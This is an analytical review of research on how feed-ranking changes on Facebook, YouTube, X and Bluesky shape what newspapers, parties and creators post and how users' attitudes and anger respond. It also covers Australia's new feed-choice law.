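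Shen then looked at the weeks around 19 July 2022, when Meta announced that it was reducing political content worldwide. The print headline serves as the comparison, since Facebook does not rank newspapers' front pages. In a simplified form, the regression is

gap between post and print = b₀ × print slant + b₁ × print slant × after

with every slant measured as a distance from zero. The coefficient b₀ gives the extra gap for each point of print slant before the announcement, and b₁ gives the change afterwards.

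| Weeks either side | Gap per point before | Change (b₁) | Gap per point after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | −0.28 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.71 | −0.30 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.21 | 0.46 |

Within two weeks the gap had shrunk by about two-fifths. The papers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of their headlines did not change relative to print. Shen also ran the test on dates when Facebook had announced nothing and found no significant effect. If the result is right, professional newsrooms can adapt almost at once. This is not surprising, because many employ editors whose job is to get stories seen on social media.

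In another of Shen's regressions, each point of print slant went with 0.34 points of slant in the post before the announcement and 0.62 afterwards. Posts for stories with partisan print headlines therefore became more partisan as they moved closer to print, so the move toward print does not show that online headlines became more neutral. This is probably because a copied headline keeps the partisan phrase that rewriting often removes. It fits Shen's argument that papers put less work into political posts once they expected fewer people to see them. His estimate that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant papers add online comes from a model of readers, outlets and the platform, not from the events of July 2022.

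The timing of the announcement also raises doubts. Facebook had been testing the policy in the United States since early 2021, so American papers may already have felt much of its effect. Shen found that the average post lost about 27% of its views in the three weeks after the announcement, with engagement per view unchanged. A lasting fall of that size should also have reduced reactions, but Talaga and colleagues found no changepoint in reactions to American news that July. And the three-week comparison period began four days after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, when political headlines were unusual.

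Facebook adjusted its ranking in December 2013 and again in August 2014 to favour quality news over uninformative posts. In an earlier study that also used print as a baseline, *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs estimate that German newspapers then posted about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook than expected from their print editions. The increase was politically balanced, apart from a larger rise in coverage of the Left Party, which had been underrepresented. A ranking change can therefore improve what newspapers post, but because the two updates came eight months apart, it is hard to say how quickly newspapers responded.

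### YouTube creators and the ten-minute mark

For years, YouTube allowed only one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes and set no technical limit for longer ones. Most creators did not know this until November 2015, when YouTube launched a tool for placing breaks that made the rule obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, used the launch to study how German creators respond to money. The rule stayed the same, and so did the ranking as far as anyone has reported, but creators suddenly learned that longer videos could earn more from ads.

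Kerkhof used each channel's typical video length before the launch. Comparing creators who lengthened their videos with those who did not would be misleading, because creators who want more money may differ from others in many ways. A creator whose videos ran nine minutes needed one more minute to reach the ten-minute mark, while one whose videos ran four minutes needed six more. Channels that happened to be close to ten minutes were therefore more likely to lengthen their videos, whatever their attitude to money.

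The published version, Kerkhof (2024), covers more than 15,000 creators and a million videos, and finds that the chance to show more advertisements made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to produce mainstream content. In the earlier version, this drop is roughly half the starting level. Kerkhof argues that viewers dislike advertisements and will leave for a similar channel, so a creator who wants to show more of them looks for a niche with fewer rivals. The effect came from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had enough viewers to make the effort worthwhile.

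The rule was in place before November 2015, and most creators had missed it. This is evidence that creators don't adapt instantly to a reward they must discover for themselves. But the study compares the periods before and after the launch, so we can't tell from it whether creators changed their videos within a week of learning the rule or over the following year.

Creators do not always adapt by copying whatever is popular. Kerkhof contrasts her result with a 2013 study by Sun and Zhu, in which bloggers on a Chinese platform moved towards mainstream topics after the platform began to share advertising revenue. Those advertisements did not interrupt readers, so bloggers could seek the largest audience without driving it away.

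Ranking also gave creators a reason to lengthen their videos. Five months after YouTube's move to watch time in March 2012, the company was advising creators not to change the length of their videos to suit it, so some had reacted by then. The trade publication Digiday later described creators who made longer videos in the hope that more watch time would lead YouTube to recommend them. One executive at a video network put the ideal length at 10 to 16 minutes. But no study seems to have tracked the length of the same channels' uploads through 2012, so the evidence on how fast creators in general responded is anecdotal.

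Video lengths could in principle show whether creators want watch time or advertising breaks. If they want watch time, each extra minute should help a little, so lengths should drift upwards with no gap just below ten minutes. If they want advertising breaks, many videos should end just past the ten-minute mark and few just before it. PremiumBeat, a company that licenses music for videos, observed that videos often end just after ten minutes, and that average length had risen for a decade before settling around there. YouTube later lowered the threshold for advertising breaks to eight minutes. If creators respond quickly to advertising rules, the cluster should have moved to eight minutes within weeks, while a slow shift would suggest habit.

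### Parties and publishers after 2018

The evidence on political parties comes from 14,293 Facebook posts that parties in 12 countries, including Poland and Spain, published in the two weeks before the European Parliament elections of 2014 and 2019. Trained coders classified the posts and could put a single post in several categories.

| Share of posts | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to evoke anger, fear or similar emotions | 4.7% | 8% |
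| Attacked opponents | 5% | 7% |
| Dramatised or exaggerated | 4.7% | 6% |
| Contained populist content | 4% | 6% |

All four increased, but the 2019 levels are far from the 80% of their own posts that one Polish party's staff had estimated were negative. Part of the difference must come from how "negative" is defined, since a party worker might count any complaint about prices.

Data from only the 2014 and 2019 elections cannot show when the change happened. The share of emotional posts would rise from 4.7% to 8% with either a steady increase of 0.7 points a year or a jump of 3.3 points in early 2018. The rise could also have come before 2018, or from political changes on the continent, where populist parties were gaining seats. The samples also differ, with 111 parties in 2014 and 116 in 2019, not all of them the same.

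The engagement figures give some idea of what parties could have learned. Emotional and dramatised posts drew about 76% more shares than other posts in 2014 and about 79% more in 2019 (main coefficients of 0.563 and 0.580), so Facebook's ranking changes between the two elections did not create this reward. Attacks on opponents had no significant effect on shares in 2014, but by 2019 they brought about 26% more shares and 29% more comments. The reward for attacks therefore grew between the elections, although data from two elections can't show whether it grew in 2018.

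Conservative parties changed most. In 2014 their posts were about as negative as those of centrist parties, and in 2019 their odds of attacking an opponent were almost four times as high. Nationalist parties were already negative and changed little. Mainstream parties seem to have copied a style that had worked for the fringe, as the model would predict. But the conservative group includes Fidesz, Hungary's governing party, which one could equally call nationalist.

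The figures on publishers date from closer to the release. According to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019), the analytics firm NewsWhip found that engagement with web stories on Facebook in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018 and about 10% higher than in 2017. This implies that engagement in 2018 was about 27% below 2017 (1.1/1.5 = 0.73). Engagement may have fallen in the year of the release and then risen because publishers lost reach at once and took a year to find what worked. The pattern could also reflect Facebook's adjustments to MSI in mid-2018, or 2018 being a quieter year for news than 2017, when Donald Trump took office.

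NewsWhip also reported that "angry" was the top reaction to political stories, and that stories about abortion and missing children were among the most commented on and shared. One false claim about New York's abortion law accounted for four of the top fifteen. The most-shared story was a 121-word item about a sex offender who might be in Waco, Texas. Its headline read "in our area" without naming the city, so readers across the country passed it on as local news.

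These counts measure what audiences did, so they cannot show that publishers had begun to produce more such stories, and they may not even show what readers liked. In *The distorting effects of producer strategies*, Stewart, Arechar and colleagues built a mathematical model in which producers who want to spread misinformation can get engagement from readers who would not choose it if they paid more attention. A publisher who copies the most-shared stories may therefore be copying stories that spread because readers were inattentive. There is also no matching list from 2017, and Pew's figures show that angry reactions to politicians were already rising then.

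### How quickly users learn outrage

Ordinary users also make content. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 7,331 Twitter users. They trained software on 26,000 tweets that people had labelled for moral outrage, then used it to detect outrage in the users' 12.7 million tweets. Users whose outraged posts had earned more likes and retweets than usual expressed more outrage in later posts. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported the finding that feedback teaches people to express outrage.

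The effect of any one reward is small. According to The Swaddle's *How retweets and likes on social media reward moral outrage*, a doubling of likes and retweets leads to 2–3% more outrage. Someone who writes 40 outraged tweets a year and receives one such boost would write about one more if the effect lasted all year. If each boost permanently raised outrage by 2.5%, compounding, outrage would double after about 28 boosts. These two cases imply very different speeds of adaptation, and the estimate doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

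Users also learn by watching others. According to Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged*, this can happen as soon as someone logs on and sees what their network is talking about. A ranking change that puts more angry posts at the top could change what people think is normal the day it is released, even before anyone has been rewarded for copying them. But Brady and colleagues did not test a ranking change, and people would also learn from likes in a chronological feed.

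### The argument that ranking selects the supply

Clementson (2026) clearly states the idea behind most of this work in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary published in November in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. It describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson argues that this explains how experiments can find little short-term persuasion while the wider system still faces serious risks.

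Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, makes a similar case about politicians, journalists and movements, who compete for attention that platforms measure and price. He thinks the large experiments on users measured the wrong thing. Munger goes further in a blog essay, calling audience feedback on producers "by far the largest effect" of social media, though he presents this as the implication of his model of supply and demand.

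There is good evidence that audiences reward some styles more than others, as the European party posts show, and that producers learn from these rewards, as Kerkhof's creators and Brady's Twitter users did. The claim that ranking changes the overall supply of content is the least certain. Clementson's argument explains how the small effects on beliefs in experiments could coexist with a large effect on supply, but they are not evidence for one, because we would expect the same results if platforms had little influence of any kind.

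The cuts to political content after 2021 are a reasonable test, and they count against a simple version of the theory, which predicts that political posts become rarer when their reach falls. Reach fell by more than half, but the pages and groups that Zaman and colleagues sampled published almost as many political posts as before, Shen's newspapers did not post less after the announcement, and fringe accounts in Italy posted more. Newspapers cover politics because that is their business, and sharing a finished article on Facebook takes little effort. Selection may work faster on style than on subject, or it may take longer than two or three years to push producers out.

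Gradual adaptation is also an assumption. If Shen is right about headlines, part of the supply can change in two weeks. The speed of selection depends on how large the reward is and how often producers reconsider what they do.

### When the reward goes away

Meta's 2022 policy withdrew a reward, so Shen's result is the closest thing to a test of whether producers revert. The newspapers apparently stopped doing some of the extra work on political headlines within weeks. Reverting was easy for them because the print headline already existed. It would be harder for a party that has hired a combative social media team, or a creator whose subscribers came for quarrels.

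Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, give another reason to expect a slow return. They review evidence that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing content earns likes, and that sharing it can become a habit with repetition. Habits can outlast the rewards that formed them. They propose changing the feedback so that users signal trust in a post instead of liking it. This resembles the last column of the model above, where the platform pushes the other way, more than the middle column, where it only stops pushing.

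Feeds seem to recover sooner. Conference notes on Snurb.info describe an analysis in which Facebook's penalty on partisan sharing, from the third quarter of 2020, clearly affected how many views each share brought, and the old pattern returned when Facebook rolled the penalty back. Those figures measure what Facebook distributed, so partisan producers may have changed nothing in the meantime. Similarly, no published count shows whether pages wrote fewer posts designed to anger people after Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020.

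### What a weekly record would show

Answering most of these questions requires the same data: every post by a fixed group of producers, week by week, from a year before a release until a year after its reversal. A language model could label the posts for tone, as Zaman and colleagues did for political content. The same version of the model should label posts from every year, because a new version might rate the same posts as angrier.

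Such a record would not have to be very large. If attacks rose from 5% of posts before a release to 7% afterwards, a researcher comparing one week from each period would need about 1,100 posts per week to detect the change at two standard errors. The European parties published around 4,100 posts a week before the 2019 election, so a group that posted a third as much would be enough. Parties post less outside campaigns, though, and the researcher would have to avoid election periods, because elections change the tone of politics whatever the ranking.

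A study that follows the same producers over time misses those who quit and those who replace them. Suppose 100 pages post equally often, and 20% of their posts are quarrelsome. A year after a release, 80 of the pages are still active, and 25% of their posts are quarrelsome. The other 20, which were typical of the original group, have closed and been replaced by 20 new pages, where 60% of posts are quarrelsome. The overall share is now 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 32%. Of the 12-point rise, 4 points (0.8 × 5) come from the surviving pages and 8 (0.2 × 40) from the replacement of pages. Researchers who studied only the survivors would conclude that producers had hardly adapted.

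A comparison outside the platform is just as important. For newspapers, researchers can use print headlines. Parties and creators often publish on several platforms, so a researcher could compare a party's Facebook posts with its posts on a platform that had not changed its ranking. If both became angrier in the same week, the cause was probably politics rather than the ranking change.

Shen's data stop in December 2024, and Meta reversed its policy on 7 January 2025, so extending the data past the reversal would be an easy way to test how quickly American newspapers adapt. If they had stopped reworking their political headlines because Facebook no longer rewarded it, the gap between their posts and their print headlines should have reopened within weeks of the reversal. If it did not, either the papers had lost the habit or something other than ranking had closed the gap in 2022.

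## Do users' attitudes and anger shift, and do they shift back?

Researchers have tested how feeds affect users by randomly assigning people to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. In the large Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020, three months on a different feed did not measurably change political attitudes. Later experiments shifted feelings about the parties by one or two points on a 100-point scale, and one on X moved some political opinions to the right. None of them followed the same people through a change and its reversal, so the evidence on whether attitudes shift back is indirect.

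### The 2020 election experiments

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to run experiments with academics led by Natalie Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The first four papers from the project documented how changes to the ranking alter what people see, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023). One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment that switched a random group of consenting users from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed for three months. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part, including the control groups.

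People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their views on issues, feelings about the parties and political knowledge did not change significantly.

This result is not due to a small sample. With 23,000 people in two groups, a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations would be detectable at two standard errors, and a survey taken beforehand makes the test even more sensitive. But opposite effects could have cancelled out, because the chronological feed showed people less incivility and more untrustworthy content.

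*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a page from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, summarises a companion experiment in which Facebook removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. This more directly tests the part of MSI that rewarded long reshare chains. Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. Facebook's staff had good reasons to worry about what reshares spread, but removing them from individual feeds did not detectably change people's beliefs or opinions, or make them less polarised, within three months.

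### Facebook's emergency measures

The control group in these experiments used Facebook's normal ranking, which Meta changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed around the election. Many were meant to limit false claims of voter fraud by showing less news from untrustworthy sources. Guess and colleagues did not report the changes.

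Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links to compare views of news from reliable and unreliable outlets over about a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the unreliable outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than at other times. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of this difference.

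By a rough calculation, the ranked feed would normally show 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of the 41% less seen in the experiment. The experiment ran for 91 days, from 24 September to 23 December, and the low period covered 51 of them. If ranked feeds had 24% less untrustworthy content than usual on those 51 days, their average over the experiment was 0.866 of the normal level. With the chronological feed set at 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1, so its normal level would be 59.1/0.866 ≈ 68. Even if the emergency changes had covered all 91 days, the normal gap would still be 22%.

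The calculation assumes that the emergency changes did not affect the chronological feed. It also mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", because Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets while Guess and colleagues counted posts by accounts with at least two reports against them. On these figures, the emergency changes made the ranked feed look better than usual, but the comparison would probably have come out the same way without them.

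Guess and colleagues had written in their paper that the results might have differed if the comparison had been with another ranking system. This is a fair defence of the experiment, which measured what happened when people left the feed Facebook was running at the time, but a weaker defence of the conclusion that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation, which concerns Facebook's ranking in general. The dispute does not change the finding that attitudes stayed the same, but it does limit how far that finding applies to an ordinary year.

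The emergency measures were themselves a release of ranking changes, which apparently altered the mix of news that Facebook users saw for about four months, until the company withdrew them. The public does not know when most of the 63 changes began or ended, so nobody outside Meta can match the fall in views to particular measures.

### Reranking hostile posts

Later researchers changed the ranking of specific kinds of post rather than comparing whole ranking systems. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. The participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or disregard for democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and the extension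 treated a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three were a baseline without changes. For the following week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Each group had its own control group. People rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100:

| | Hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party after the experiment | 95% confidence interval |
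|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (727 people, with controls) | −91% | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts (529 people, with controls) | +23% | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The changes are in opposite directions and similar in size, as one would expect if hostile posts cause some of the hostility. Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts moved people about as far as removing nine-tenths of them. A few extra posts may matter more than many missing ones, but both intervals nearly include zero, so the sizes are too uncertain to compare.

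Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the rise in American polarisation. That comparison indicates the size of the effect but not how long it lasts, because participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended. About a third of the posts these participants saw on X were political, and about a tenth were hostile political posts. Meta estimates that politics makes up only about 3% of what people see on Facebook, so the same change there would remove far fewer posts.

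A longer experiment produced a smaller effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five altered feeds against a control group, among 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One version raised posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also lowered toxic posts. Two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties or that both sides would probably value. The last added news from 95 credible outlets.

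On average, the five versions reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points. People became slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. The two versions that worked best were the one that both lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044).

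An effect of 0.027 is about the smallest that the 2020 experiments could have distinguished from zero, so their null results conflict with the positive result of 2024 less than they appear to. Stray and colleagues also tested ten outcomes, and only three changed significantly. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). All five versions moved polarisation in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the five comparisons weren't independent because they shared one control group.

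The extension worked only on computers, but most people read social media on their phones, so a full change could have a larger effect. The other significant outcomes were that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. A company that judged these versions only by time spent would probably have launched them on X and rejected them on Facebook.

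### Anger while scrolling

Piccardi and colleagues also measured emotions, using short surveys inside the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 less sadness than their control group. People who saw more of them reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 more sadness than theirs. Calm and excitement did not change.

The final survey found no significant difference in any of these emotions. This is the closest any of the experiments comes to showing a reaction that fades, and it suggests that anger rises with a post and falls soon after. But the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion over the previous week, on a five-point scale, and this coarser question could have missed a small lasting change.

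On this evidence, a release that ranks angry posts higher could make users angrier on the first day and less angry soon after the platform withdraws it. Changes in feelings about the other party lasted at least until the next day, so they may build up with repeated anger, but a week is too short to tell.

William Brady, who led the earlier study of how Twitter users learn outrage, later ran an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how his team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts.

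The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. The researchers used the same ranking formula throughout, but the news had changed. An outsider who saw only the feeds might have concluded that the platform had released an update in November.

Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently from the other groups. In the earlier Twitter study, people who received more likes for outrage later expressed more of it. The two results are compatible because the Bluesky experiment changed what people read, not the reward they got for posting. Users with the less extreme feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than those with the engagement feed. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not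 carry over to other platforms.

A *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* study of 715 X users in autumn 2024, which Nikita Bier responded to in August 2026, concerns the same kind of content. It links the weight that X's ranking gives to likely replies with posts that clash with users' values. Press reports said the effect was stronger for Democrats. The study is observational, so it can show what X displayed to these people but not how they would have felt with a different feed. Democrats might have seen more posts they disliked because of who was posting during the campaign. X has since raised the weight of replies between friends, which may have changed the pattern.

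### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that, unlike those so far, switched people in both directions between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between "For you", which the algorithm ranks, and "Following", which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. About 76% of the participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

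This produced four groups, shown here with their averages at the end:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share of policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Call the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
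| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on all three political questions. On an index combining the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched away from the ranked feed moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant, even though that comparison had three times as many participants. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their feelings about the parties.

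In the table, the people who switched to the ranked feed ended up close to those who had used it all along. If the two groups were otherwise alike, seven weeks would have been enough to produce most of the ranked feed's effect, which would be much closer to a sudden change than a gradual one. But users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more often white, and they used X more for news. Reweighting the data for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain why the two groups responded differently.

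The ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. The effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Still, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

Gauthier and colleagues think their result helps explain the null result of 2020, because Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave a ranked feed. This explanation works for opinions on policy and events, but not for affective polarisation, which did not move in either direction on X. On that measure, the X experiment supports the earlier null result.

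### What remains after a release

The asymmetry probably arises because users follow new accounts that they discover through the ranked feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not restore their old feed.

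Long-standing users of the ranked feed had already followed accounts because of it before the experiment. When they switched to the chronological feed, they lost the posts that X recommended but kept following those accounts, and their follow lists barely changed over the seven weeks. Nobody switched to the ranked feed and then back, so the idea that opinions would also persist among people who had newly switched to it is an inference from the long-standing users.

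A platform that withdraws a release may therefore undo only part of its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ranking leads a user to follow 20 accounts she would not otherwise have found, and that after the platform withdraws it, she unfollows 2% of the remaining ones each month. She would still follow about 16 of them after a year and about 10 after three years, so her feed would take years to return to its old state even though the ranking did so in a day.

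The same mechanism works in reverse when a release hides accounts. After Meta lifted its limits on political content, Italian politicians regained only about two-thirds of their reach, perhaps partly because they had had fewer chances to win new followers for more than three years.

MSI's lasting effects on users should be different, since it favoured posts from friends and groups that people already had. Any such effects would have to come from new groups they joined, the habit of commenting, or pages they stopped following because the posts no longer appeared. Nobody seems to have measured any of these after the company weakened MSI in 11 countries in 2018.

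### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, so, like the platforms' own A/B tests, they don't measure how producers and friends would respond to a full release. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They expect a full release to have a larger effect, because users who are less polarised like and share posts that are less polarising, and creators would have a reason to make more constructive ones.

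It is hard to know how much larger the total effect would be. In the Facebook voting experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, effects through friends brought the total to 5.7 times the direct effect. If the same ratio applied here, a 1.5-point reduction in the gap between parties would become 8.5 points, which is about fourteen years of rising American polarisation at 0.6 points a year. But there is no particular reason to think that feelings about parties spread the way voting does, and the ratio could be below one if people who want angry politics moved to another app when their feed became calmer.

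Changes in norms are also difficult to detect by experimenting on individuals. On Bluesky, the engagement feed made people see their network as more hostile without changing their own behaviour. If all users got that impression at once, some might decide that hostility is normal and join in, or give up on politics. But in an experiment on 2,000 people, a participant's friends mostly have other feeds and behave as before, so she can learn from them that people are less hostile than her feed suggests.

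The short length of the studies is another limit. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a ranking change, which would mean that Piccardi's one-week study and Gauthier's seven-week study ended before users had adjusted. Effects that depend on children growing up with one ranking system, or on parties recruiting candidates who do well in it, would take many years to appear.

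### Australia's choice of feed

The closest thing to a change for all users will come from Australia. In September 2026 its government published a draft law that would let people choose whether recommendations appear in their default feed. Parliament passed the final version, the Digital Duty of Care law, on 25 November, and it takes effect 12 months later, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that the Senate approved it by 36 votes to 23, with the opposition Coalition against. Companies that break the law face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is greater.

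Under the "My Feed, My Way" rule, people over 16 choose between a feed with recommended posts and one with only the accounts they follow. The law does not make chronological feeds the default. The Indian Express' *Australia may let users switch off algorithmic feeds* reported in September that platforms would have to ask new and existing users which feed they want, instead of leaving the choice in a settings menu. Press reports cover whose posts users can choose to see but include little about the order of those posts, so a platform might still rank the followed accounts by predicted engagement.

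Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, warned in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that few people may change their feed because social media encourages inertia. The European Union already requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, but its regulators have complained that the option was not simple enough to use.

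If few users opt out, national surveys would not detect a change in attitudes. If a tenth of users opt out and their attitudes shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the average among all users moves by 0.01, and detecting that would take two surveys of about 80,000 people each. The people who opt out would also differ from those who don't, as users of X's chronological feed differed from other users, so comparing the two groups afterwards would not show the feed's effect. Gauthier's results also suggest that leaving a ranked feed changes few opinions, since people keep the accounts they already follow.

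Researchers would do better to study the people who produce posts. In the earlier invented example, quarrelsome posts lose their advantage over friendly ones only if more than four-fifths of users opt out of the ranking that favours quarrels. Opt-outs in Australia could still affect its politicians' posts, because the real threshold may be lower and these politicians post mostly for Australians. If many users did opt out in late 2027, researchers could compare Australian politicians' posts with those of New Zealand politicians, week by week. But Australia must hold a federal election by 2028, which would make its politicians' posts angrier under any feed.

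Australia has barred children under 16 from having social media accounts since December 2025, so many of those who turn 16 after that will choose a feed before they have followed anyone. They would be the first large group in which some people start without recommendations. Differences that grow between those people and their peers would be better evidence of ranking's effect than changes in older users who switch it off, though the new users also choose their feeds rather than being assigned them at random.

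Randomising the prompt would solve this problem. If platforms showed it to half of their users three months before the rest, or to one state before another, researchers could compare everyone who had received it with everyone who had not, regardless of what each user chose. Starting with one state would also let researchers measure some of the producers' response, because state politicians and local newspapers have mostly local audiences. The reports on the law do not mention any such plan.

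Another part of the law may help more with dating releases. Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* that platforms must notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks of harm. If the regulator published these notices, researchers would have a list of release dates that the companies considered important, instead of choosing among hundreds of announcements. But companies will initially decide which changes count as significant, and a gradual series of small weight changes might never qualify.
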